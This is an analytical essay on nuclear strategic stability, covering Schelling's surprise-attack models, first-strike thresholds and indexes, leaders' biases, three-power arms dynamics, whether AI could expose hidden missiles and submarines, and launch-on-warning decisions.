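"Strategic stability" has no agreed meaning. Schelling recalled in a 2013 volume that in his day "We all knew what was meant by stability". In the same volume James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, wrote that the term's supporters had never settled on one definition and that some had not offered any. Elbridge Colby, who co-edited the volume, proposed that a situation is stable if no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons except to defend its vital interests in extreme circumstances. His definition would make some first use compatible with stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) more strictly requires that rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. The American defence think tank NIPP (2021) wanted Washington to agree on a meaning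 at home before it discussed stability with Moscow.

Strategists also disagree about how hard stability is to achieve. In his 1959 article *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that it took constant effort. Others thought that a few survivable weapons were enough and that an opponent could do little to upset the balance. Gavin asks why, if they were right, the superpowers needed elaborate treaties. He also doubts that a weapon's technical features determine whether it is stabilising. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. Mobility makes a missile harder to destroy, and American negotiators had listed it as stabilising, but the deployment led to the last great crisis of the Cold War.

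### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into war. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

A simple version of the problem gives mutual restraint a cost of 0. Striking first costs a state *a*, the damage from whatever the opponent can still fire back, and being struck first costs it *b*. If the state thinks the opponent will strike with probability *q*, waiting costs it *qb* on average. It should strike only if

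*q* > *a* / *b*.

With *a* = 80 and *b* = 100, the state should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 80%. If new weapons let it destroy more of the opponent's forces and *a* falls to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk".

He used the idea to criticise a plan to put American missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected launchers that were slow to fire. Suppose *a* is 80 and *b* is 100 for both superpowers before the missiles arrive. (Ellsberg gave the direction of each change, but the figures here are invented.) A Soviet first strike would destroy most of the new missiles, so the Soviet *a* rises only to 82. But if the United States struck first, it could use them all, which might raise the Soviet *b* to 160 and lower the American *a* to 50. The Soviet threshold is now 51% and the American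 one 50%. A planner who looked only at the cost of an unprovoked Soviet attack would think deterrence had improved. Ellsberg preferred submarines and protected or mobile missiles, which bring the Soviet *a* closer to *b*. If the two were equal, the Soviet Union would have no reason to strike first even if it were certain an attack was coming.

Schelling asked whether *q* would grow simply because each side worried about the other's worries. His first answer was that it would not, provided both sides were rational and well informed. Suppose state A has a threshold of 80% and state B one of 30%, and both know that there is a 25% chance that each will attack through madness or accident. Neither has reason to strike deliberately, and both know this, so their fear does not grow. If A's chance of attacking through madness or accident is instead 35%, B should strike first. A foresees this, becomes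 certain it will be attacked, and tries to strike first too. The danger therefore stays the same unless at least one side crosses its threshold, which is enough to bring about war.

A state can therefore benefit from making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, or they cannot do business. In the same way, the United States might be safer if it paid for a better Soviet warning system.

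Fear builds up gradually if it makes people more likely to shoot by mistake. Suppose each state's chance of attacking is 2% plus 0.9 times the chance it thinks the other will attack. Both start at 2%. As each responds to the other's risk, its own rises to 3.8%, then to 5.4%, and eventually settles at 20%. If the multiplier were 0.5, it would settle at 4%. More generally, a starting risk *e* and a multiplier *k* lead to *e* / (1 − *k*), and if *k* is 1 or more, the fear never settles. If the two states have different multipliers, the fear settles only when their product is below 1, so a calm state can partly make up for a jumpy one.

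Rational governments can behave like this too. Warning systems sometimes miss attacks and sometimes raise false alarms. A government that is more worried about an attack will act on less evidence, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. A committee could have the same effect if its members have different thresholds for striking, since more of them vote to strike as the danger grows. Both sides would gain from an agreement to demand more evidence, but neither could see whether the other was keeping it.

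### Schelling's two kinds of advice

Gavin's main criticism is that Schelling wanted both to reduce the fear of war and to exploit it. *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin in 1961, recommended that the superpowers accept their mutual vulnerability and cooperate to avoid a war neither wanted, while *The Strategy of Conflict* explained how to gain by manipulating the risk of war.

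That summer President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on the crisis over West Berlin, an enclave that NATO could not defend with conventional forces. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which the targets mattered less than the message. In 1983 Paul Nitze, a senior defence official during the crisis, recalled objecting that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States 12, until one side decided to take advantage of a first strike instead.

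Under the two models, Schelling's positions seem partly compatible. In the brinkmanship example, a 2% risk of war was enough to make an opponent back down, whereas a deliberate first strike requires a risk of 30% or 80%. A state could therefore create enough danger to coerce an opponent without provoking pre-emption. But this depends on how strongly fear reinforces itself. If *k* is 0.9, a starting risk of 2% becomes 20%, and one of 3.5% becomes 35%, which exceeds the lower threshold. Nitze's objection is also hard to answer with these models, because neither government would still put the chance of a larger attack at 2% after a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.

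### Measuring first-strike stability

In the late 1980s Glenn Kent and David Thaler devised an index to compare striking first with striking second. The index, set out in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, divides each superpower's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither gains anything by striking first. If both ratios are 0.8, the index is 0.64, and if one of them falls to 0.3, the index drops to 0.24.

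The index is useful for comparing weapons plans, but it can hide a dangerous imbalance between the two sides' thresholds. Thresholds of 90% and 20% give an index of 0.18, and so do thresholds of 45% and 40%. If each side thinks there is a 25% chance of an attack, only the first pair goes to war, because 25% exceeds the 20% threshold.

In the RAND study *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) judged that the superpowers' forces were not unduly unstable, but warned that merely reducing their numbers might make them less stable. The type of weapon and how exposed it is matter more than the number. Schelling had made a similar point about limits on missiles. Suppose each missile has an 80% chance of destroying one of the enemy's, and a state needs ten survivors to retaliate adequately. If each side has 100 missiles, 20 survive an attack, but if each side has 20,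 only four survive, which is too few to retaliate adequately.

Missile defences can also lower the threshold. In the first section's example, a defence that could stop four missiles cut the damage to state A after its own first strike from 100 to 20. If B strikes first with all 50 of its missiles, the same defence only reduces the damage to A from 1,000 to 920. A's threshold therefore falls from 10% to about 2%. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that stability between the superpowers was robust at the time, but that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode it.

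The RAND index takes each side's costs as known. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) examines what happens when the two sides assess their situation differently and neither can be sure what the other believes. It distinguishes two motives for attacking: a predatory one, to gain something from an opponent who is holding back, and a pre-emptive one, to avoid being caught unprepared. More weapons always help to keep the peace if both sides have the same information and know it, but not always if their assessments differ. Suppose a build-up raises *a* from 80 to 90 and *b* from 100 to 160. A state hoping for easy gains has more reason to hold back, but the threshold for a state that fears an attack falls from 80% to 56%. The published version calls the effect of adding weapons "nonmonotonic", meaning it can change direction as stockpiles grow.

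Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström offer a reason to doubt that any of this applies to nuclear war. In *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), aggression encourages aggression only if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects its opponent to be aggressive becomes more cautious, as in a game of chicken. Nuclear war would do enormous damage, so it seems to belong in the second category. But this reasoning probably fits the early moves of a crisis better than the last one, because a state can back down over a disputed province but cannot avoid an attack by backing down once the missiles are in the air.

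### Whether anyone would strike first

The threshold matters only if a leader could see a nuclear first strike as the lesser evil. For the United States and Russia today, this is hard to imagine. Each has forces that would probably survive an attack, so *a* is close to *b*. Warning information during a crisis is also unlikely to make anyone 95% certain. Striking first would also mean killing millions of people because of a prediction that might be wrong, and the model leaves out how a leader would feel about that.

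The United States in the early 1960s was a more plausible candidate, because it had far more long-range weapons than the Soviet Union. Gavin notes in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, a podcast interview, that Kennedy's government did look into a pre-emptive nuclear war. He traces the American interest in going first to the problem of defending West Germany, for which he sees four possible solutions:

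- Both superpowers could have gone home and let Germany reunify, which looked too much like the years before the Second World War.
- The United States could have matched the Soviet army with some 90 divisions, which Eisenhower feared would turn it into a garrison state.
- West Germany could have built its own nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union might have gone to war to prevent.
- The United States could use nuclear weapons early, against Soviet forces that were still mobilising in Eastern Europe, so that they did not explode on German soil.

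It chose the last. On this account, the pressure to strike first came more from a promise to an ally than from fear of a surprise attack. Builder (1978), in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, argued openly that the United States should be able to attack Soviet nuclear forces first, because it needed a believable nuclear threat more than the Soviet Union did. He rejected the common view that such capabilities are inherently destabilising. They would make promises to allies more credible by lowering the American *a*, but they would also raise the Soviet *b*, giving Soviet leaders more reason to pre-empt. Ellsberg had opposed a similar idea in 1960 for this reason.

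There are few clear examples of states attacking because they feared an imminent attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted three among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Gavin would question including the First World War. Schelling and his colleagues believed that mobilisation timetables had forced Europe into war in 1914, but most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political decisions. Gavin thinks Schelling and his colleagues also misread Pearl Harbor. The place and time of the Japanese attack surprised American leaders, but they knew that their demands on Japan had made war likely.

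This is good evidence that fear of a surprise attack rarely starts a war by itself, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear crises. Before 1945 no first strike could have destroyed a great power in half an hour, and since then governments have spent heavily on submarines and other forces that reduce the advantage of going first. No state has launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike, but that might be because the fear was exaggerated or because these precautions worked.

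### Leaders who misjudge the odds

Even if the costs favour restraint, leaders act on their own estimates of them. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that the assumption of rationality behind deterrence is often false. She concentrates on four biases:

- **Overconfidence** means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. In experimental war games, more confident players were likelier to attack.
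- **The planning fallacy** is the tendency to expect one's own plans to go faster and more smoothly than similar plans have in the past. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine within three days.
- **The illusion of validity** is too much trust in predictions that make a coherent story. In one study, people rated a nuclear war that followed a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible.
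- **The prominence effect** is the tendency to let one value, such as protecting one's own citizens, override all the others when justifying a choice.

The first two could make a leader underestimate *a*, because he would expect his strike to destroy more than it will. A convincing story about the enemy's plans could make him overestimate *q*. Small errors can be enough to change his decision. Suppose *a* is really 80, *b* is 100 and the true chance of an attack is 40%, so he should wait. If he believes that *a* is 60 and the chance is 65%, he will strike.

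McDermott thinks the danger is greatest under personalist leaders, who dominate their governments and choose advisers for loyalty. Time pressure makes it worse by encouraging quick, emotional judgments. But biases can also favour restraint. An overconfident leader may refuse to believe that anyone would dare attack him, as Stalin did in 1941 when he ignored evidence of a German invasion. Most of the experiments she cites did not involve national leaders or nuclear decisions.

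Her evidence therefore undermines predictions of a particular leader's behaviour more than it undermines the comparison of *a*, *b* and *q*. If leaders misjudge these quantities, it makes sense to keep the true threshold high, so that only a very large mistake would lead to war. A leader who doesn't mind dying, such as one with a painful terminal illness, is a harder case for the model, because no retaliation may be enough to deter him. McDermott wants leaders to rehearse decisions and to use checklists that make them ask why they might be wrong, though she admits that the leaders who most need such help are the least likely to accept it.

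### Three nuclear powers

Most of this theory assumes two opponents. The United States now faces both Russia and China, whose arsenal is growing rapidly, and in 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that forces planned for one nuclear rival would not be enough for two.

Suppose the United States, Russia and China each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a missile. If Russia attacks the United States alone, 200 American missiles survive. If Russia and China attack together, they can aim two warheads at every missile, and only 40 survive. American planners might therefore want 2,000 missiles. But in a crisis that did not involve China, the United States could aim all 2,000 at Russia, and only 40 Russian missiles would survive. It could do the same to China. Russia and China would therefore each have reason to see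 the larger American force as able to disarm them, even if it was meant to deter both.

If Russia and China each respond by building up to 2,000 missiles, the United States needs 4,000 to match their combined total. The three countries cannot each have at least as many missiles as the other two combined. If the United States and Russia both did, China would have to have none.

To retaliate, though, a state needs weapons that survive a first strike. If 200 warheads are enough to deter each of two opponents, 400 on submarines that nobody can find would deter both, however many missiles they built. The competition becomes much harder to stop if planners also want to destroy the opponents' weapons, because every new Chinese silo is then another target. China's history suggests that states don't have to match their rivals' arsenals. Gavin points out that until recently China seemed relatively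 relaxed about facing two rivals with far larger arsenals.

A third power also changes how fear spreads. In the earlier model, with a starting risk of 2% and a multiplier of 0.45, the risk settles at just under 4% each for two states, and at 20% each for three states that all react to both of the others. If Russia and China do not fear each other, it settles at only about 6% for the United States and 5% each for Russia and China. A third power can also encourage restraint, because a state that used most of its missiles against one opponent would be weak against the other. Schelling saw that two states have less reason to relax their alert systems together if they must also watch for an attack from elsewhere, though they could still gain by doing so. He also cited work by Arthur Lee Burns on a mischievous third party that provokes a war between the other two.

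### What AI could change

AI could affect crisis stability through any of the quantities in these models:

- **The cost of striking first, *a*.** This would fall if software helped a state find and destroy more of its opponent's forces or disrupt the opponent's command network. It would rise if the opponent used software to hide or protect them better.
- **The cost of being struck first, *b*.** This depends on how much damage the opponent's attack would do, so more capable weapons could raise it and better protection could lower it.
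- **The estimated chance of an attack, *q*.** Software that sorts intelligence could make a leader's estimate more accurate, or could give him false confidence in a wrong one.
- **The sensitivity of each side to the other's fear, *k*.** Faster operations might leave less time to check a frightening report, while faster analysis might leave more.

Trinkunas and Lin describe possible effects in both directions, although they and their fellow contributors are pessimistic about the short to medium term. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the Estonia experiment, thinks crisis stability will also affect how states use AI. In an abstract in Texas National Security Review's *Roundtables*, he suggests that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. If so, the states most afraid of losing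 their weapons in a first strike would be the most likely to take that risk.

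## Whether retaliatory forces can still hide

The damage an attacker would suffer after a first strike depends mostly on how many weapons the victim has left to fire back. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways to protect those weapons. A state can harden them by putting missiles in reinforced underground silos. It can conceal them by moving them around on trucks or sending them to sea in submarines. It can also have so many, of such different kinds, that an attacker would struggle to destroy them all. Strategists call a force survivable if enough of it would still be usable after an attack.

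Accurate missiles have made hardening much less useful. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, against about 90% by 2017. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) adds that the attacker can now use much smaller warheads. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so if it lands twice as close to the silo, it needs only an eighth of the power. An accurate warhead could also explode in the air instead of on the ground, which causes far less fallout. Press worries that a leader might be less reluctant to order such an attack.

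Silos still force an attacker to use warheads on them. But a state that does not want to depend on launch on warning must rely mainly on weapons the attacker cannot find. Russia and China have both missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which can leave their bases in a crisis. Britain has only submarines, while North Korea and Pakistan rely heavily on mobile launchers.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

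In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that the same search would be easier today. Radar satellites can see through cloud, drones can watch one place for hours, and ground sensors can pick up the vibrations of heavy vehicles. Press thinks AI makes these tools more useful, because machine learning is best at picking out faint patterns in noisy data. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn discussed the danger to retaliatory forces in a 2018 RAND paper, and in 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI would end mutual assured destruction.

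Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will expose retaliatory forces, but in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours they set out the case that it could. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could learn to recognise launchers from the ones China parades through Beijing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that mobile launchers also need guards and often a separate crew for the warheads, and that the vehicles and radio messages of these escorts can reveal where the launchers are.

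Faster analysis could help an attacker a great deal, because the area where a mobile launcher might be grows with the square of the delay. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 km/h and a nuclear warhead can destroy it from 5 km away. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores roads and overlapping blasts. If analysts take 30 minutes to spot the launcher and a missile takes another 15 to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km, and the attacker needs about 36 warheads to cover the area. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the attacker needs about five. But software does not shorten the missile's flight, and if the launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker needs about 18 even with the faster analysis.

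### From one launcher to all of them

To disarm an opponent, an attacker has to complete several steps:

1. Detect objects that might be launchers or submarines.
2. Identify the real ones.
3. Track them without a break until the weapons arrive.
4. Strike them all at nearly the same time, before the survivors can fire.
5. Be confident beforehand that all of this will work.

Small chances of failure at each step add up. If each of the first four steps works 95% of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only 81% of the time. Destroying it 95% of the time requires each step to work almost 99% of the time.

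Even a 95% chance of destroying each launcher is too low for a reliable disarming strike. Against 100 launchers, if the outcomes are independent, an average of five survive, and the chance that none do is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 99% chance per launcher, the attacker still has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. It needs 99.9% per launcher to raise that chance to 90%.

This calculation assumes that the launchers survive or die independently, which makes a perfect strike look less likely than it might be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tracking system works as intended and the strike destroys each launcher 99.9% of the time, and a 10% chance that the enemy has found a way to fool the system and the strike destroys only about half of them, leaving about 49 to retaliate. On average, five launchers still survive, but the chance of a perfect strike is now about 81%. A reckless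 leader might find that gamble more tempting than the first one, so the attacker's confidence in its own system matters as much as the average success rate.

It would be very hard to justify confidence that a first strike would destroy every launcher and submarine. Nobody can rehearse a strike on all of them at once, and a partial test could alert the enemy or look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably ask how they could be sure.

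### Nets, decoys and deception

Thomas MacDonald estimated in an MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, that following mobile launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. That price may be out of date. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report that a million dollars could put about 15 kg into low orbit in 1981 and 667 kg in 2018, and that SpaceX alone has more than 8,000 satellites.

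MacDonald also concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, a finding that depends less on the price of satellites. He identified several countermeasures that are cheap or that states already have, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys, and moving launchers in short bursts at times that make them hard to follow. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he said that other researchers underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume that states will operate their launchers badly. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that American radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but did not think the missiles' survival was guaranteed, since the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

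Decoys work even against software that usually identifies them correctly. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and the attacker's software classifies 90% of each correctly. If the attacker hits only the targets classified as launchers, it wastes weapons on 40 decoys and misses ten real launchers. To be sure of missing none, it would have to hit all 500 targets.

Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI can help a state mislead an opponent's sensors as well as interpret its own, so it could leave both sides less certain of what they are seeing. A defender who knows which patterns the software looks for could hide those patterns in real launchers and copy them in decoys. Press replies that AI was easier to fool in its early days and will improve with more data. He adds that even if deception keeps pace, the people who operate nuclear forces will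 feel less sure that those forces can hide.

The defender seems to have the advantage in this contest while both sides use similar technology, because it only has to create doubt, while the attacker has to know before striking that it has not been fooled. But the defender cannot be sure its tricks are working, because an attacker who has seen through them has good reason to conceal it.

### Searching the sea

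Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound, which bends as it passes through layers of different temperature and can be masked by the noise of ships and waves. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that its range seems to be shrinking despite better signal processing, because submarines have become so quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have occasionally collided with each other. Active sonar can find a quiet submarine by sending out pulses and picking up the echoes, but hull coatings absorb some of the sound. Warmer water could also sharply reduce sonar's range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to modelling by NATO scientists reported in Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines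 hide better from sonar detection*.

AI can improve the search for submarines, but it can't avoid the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 300,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. Its software detects 90% of the submarines and raises a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 empty patches. Each sweep produces nine real contacts and about 300 false ones. The navy has to check them all while the submarines keep moving, and the enemy can add false contacts by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

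Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI. The only real improvement came from using AI to process passive sonar signals, which Sanchez judged gradual and unlikely to endanger missile submarines in the coming decades. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years.

Geography makes some submarines safer than others. American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in areas called bastions that they can defend with mines, aircraft and attack submarines. Stefanick thinks better sensors and underwater drones will help protect these bastions sooner than they help an attacker, because this equipment is easier to install and maintain near home. But a submarine fleet can be vulnerable. Lieber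 and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy then, and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy does not think this ever gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land.

China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe it as a threat to American submarines. Asia Times reports a forecast that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, and a claim in Chinese articles that such a system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, object that this would take many layers of connected sensors and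 a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even if the 5% figure were right, an attacker facing ten submarines at sea would have a 40% chance of missing at least one, assuming each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Two former US officials disagreed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* about how soon submarines could become easy to find. Pranay Vaddi did not think this was close. Chris McGuire thought it infeasible to keep hiding a vessel hundreds of feet long as detection improves, and said the United States could not count on doing so even for the next five to ten years. He did not identify a sensor that would find submarines, so the technical studies provide better evidence. But the United States buys submarines to use for decades, so McGuire's advice to plan for the possibility that they will be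 found seems sensible.

### If AI speeds up the research

These forecasts could be wrong if AI greatly speeds up military research. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building weapons tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the surviving missiles. Missiles that cost $1 million each can easily overwhelm a defence whose interceptors cost $10 million each, but if interceptors cost $100,000, building more of them makes sense.

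On Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold saving looks difficult. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and overheads such as legal and financial work take 21–22%. If AI made both free, production would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so overall costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by about 70–80%. Pimpale expects them to fall somewhat, because the price of a component often includes a lot of engineering and testing, but physical labour and materials limit the savings.

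Pimpale also disagrees with Sanchez about the physics. He relies on evidence that radar satellites can detect a submarine's wake in certain conditions, and that lasers can find a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. If Sanchez is right that satellites don't really improve detection, making them cheaper won't solve the problem of finding submarines. Pimpale's argument is stronger for mobile launchers and missile defence, where known methods already work to some extent and cost is a larger part of the difficulty.

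The speed of AI advances also matters, because countermeasures take time. Lalwani accepts that a very fast advance "could really change the calculus". A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites and could respond by building more launchers or adding decoys. A breakthrough in software that found submarines using data from existing sensors would be more dangerous, because other countries might not know about it.

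### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby. One base, Belaya, is 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border. Shaw and colleagues cite reports that the drones hit nuclear-capable bombers.

The attack showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a major power's nuclear forces with cheap conventional weapons, and that distance does not protect aircraft parked in the open. It also suggests that a surprise attack could catch some of the forces that normally hide, because submarines in port and mobile launchers in their garages are in known places.

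Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers did not show that AI can find hidden weapons, because the locations of air bases are no secret. It also came nowhere near disarming Russia, whose submarines, silos and mobile missiles were untouched. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but that is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. It had also been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious non-nuclear reason to attack them. Winter-Levy suggests that a state facing a perfect missile defence might still be able to retaliate by smuggling in a nuclear device, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia.

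### Fear of being found

States can come to fear for their weapons long before a rival is able to destroy them. Suppose a state would strike only if it thought it had a 95% chance of destroying all its rival's weapons, but the rival would put its missiles on higher alert if it thought that chance had reached 10%. If both sides put the chance between those figures, the rival would raise its alert level even though the state would not deliberately attack. Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what adversaries believed it could do as on what it could do.

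Press notes that many scholars think a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, but that almost every nuclear state has wanted much more certainty that its own forces could retaliate. China was the main exception for years, but it has begun to build a force that is more likely to survive an attack. Vaddi suggests that even a 10% increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its weapons. Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, possibly before the systems they fear have been built.

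Leaders can also overestimate how well their retaliatory forces are hidden. The Soviet submarines that the United States trailed were more vulnerable than a count of submarines at sea would have suggested. An attacker may overrate its own technology too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how people often trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous, partly because leaders who believe that AI gives them better surveillance may take more risks in a crisis.

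### Does a secure force make a state more careful with AI?

Horowitz argues that states sure of their second strike take fewer risks with AI because they have little need for faster but less reliable software. A state that fears losing its weapons may accept a higher risk of an accident in return for a better chance of retaliating. If he is right, a state that gets better at tracking its rival's submarines may push the rival towards automation.

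The United States fits the thesis, since it has the most secure submarines and its senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. The American proposal for a dead hand also fits, because its supporters feared that the president would not have time to respond.

Russia fits the thesis less well. It has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But conventional weakness is different from doubt about a second strike, and Russia's submarines and mobile missiles make its retaliation much more secure than North Korea's. Fear of American missile defences could make Russia fit the thesis, provided that "confidence" includes confidence that the surviving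 missiles would reach their targets.

China had a small and vulnerable arsenal for decades, and there is no public evidence that it tried to automate retaliation. This counts somewhat against the thesis, although the technology was much less capable then. China pledged with the United States in 2024 to keep humans in control, when its forces were growing. In congressional testimony in February 2026, Horowitz called its undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. The timing of the pledge fits the thesis, but the pledge was easy to make.

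Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be more tempted by automation. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, which is consistent with his view. But "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers, and the law does not mention AI. Pakistan has reason to worry about its forces, particularly if the Arms Control Association is right that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during their 2025 war. No public evidence shows that Pakistan has responded by automating nuclear decisions.

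These cases are too few and too secret to settle the matter, and Horowitz treats it as an open empirical question. He also offers a rival explanation: autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own officers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their cases can't show which explanation is right. China's may eventually do so. If its growing fleet makes its leaders more confident, Horowitz's thesis predicts that they will be more cautious with AI, whereas distrust of subordinates would make them less cautious.

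## Acting on a warning that may be false

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has reason to fire them as soon as an attack seems to have begun. But the warning may be wrong, for example because of a faulty computer chip. If the state fires at once, it could start a nuclear war by mistake, but if it waits for proof, it could lose the missiles or the leaders it needs to retaliate.

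Launch on warning means firing before any warhead has landed. American writers often call this "launch under attack", though some use that term only for a launch after the first detonations. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that a US president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

### Keeping the option or giving it up

The main argument for launch on warning concerns missiles in silos. An enemy knows where they are, but can't count on destroying them if they might be launched before its warheads arrive. During the Cold War, American planners wanted to be able to retaliate even against a massive attack that came with little notice. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues for keeping the option now, both to help the land-based missiles survive and to discourage Russia from considering a strike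 on them. The option can deter an attacker who thinks the president might use it, even if he would be reluctant to.

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) objects that the time pressure creates unacceptable risks that the president will fail to respond to a real attack or will respond to a false one. It proposes an alternative, "decide under attack", in which he could order a delayed response. This would presumably ensure retaliation even if he were killed soon afterwards, without requiring missiles to leave their silos within minutes.

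Bruce Blair, who had described the Soviet Perimeter system in the 1990s, was harsher, calling launch on warning "infeasible and unsafe" because the warning and command systems were unreliable (Blair 2020, *Loose Cannons*). But he also thought that retaliation after an attack depended on a command system that might not survive one. This strengthens the case for launch on warning, since submarines are of little use if nobody is left who can order them to fire. A sturdier command system would make it much easier to give up launch on warning.

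A simple calculation shows how sure a leader should be before launching. Let *M* be the cost of launching by mistake, and *W* the extra cost of waiting if the attack is real. *W* leaves out the damage from the incoming warheads, because launching would not stop them. If the chance that the attack is real is *p*, launching makes sense only when

*p* > *M* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose *M* is 100. A state with most of its weapons on hidden submarines might lose only 5 by waiting, so it should launch only if it is more than 95% sure. A state with most of its weapons in silos might lose 50, so its threshold would be 67%. These figures are invented. A leader who thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake is far worse than failing to retaliate would set *M* much higher.

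### How much an alarm proves

Warning officers can say how often their sensors miss a launch and how often they raise false alarms. A leader needs a different number, the chance that an attack is under way given that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule connects them:

chance of attack, given an alarm = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the prior (the chance of an attack that day, estimated before anyone sees the alarm), *d* is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

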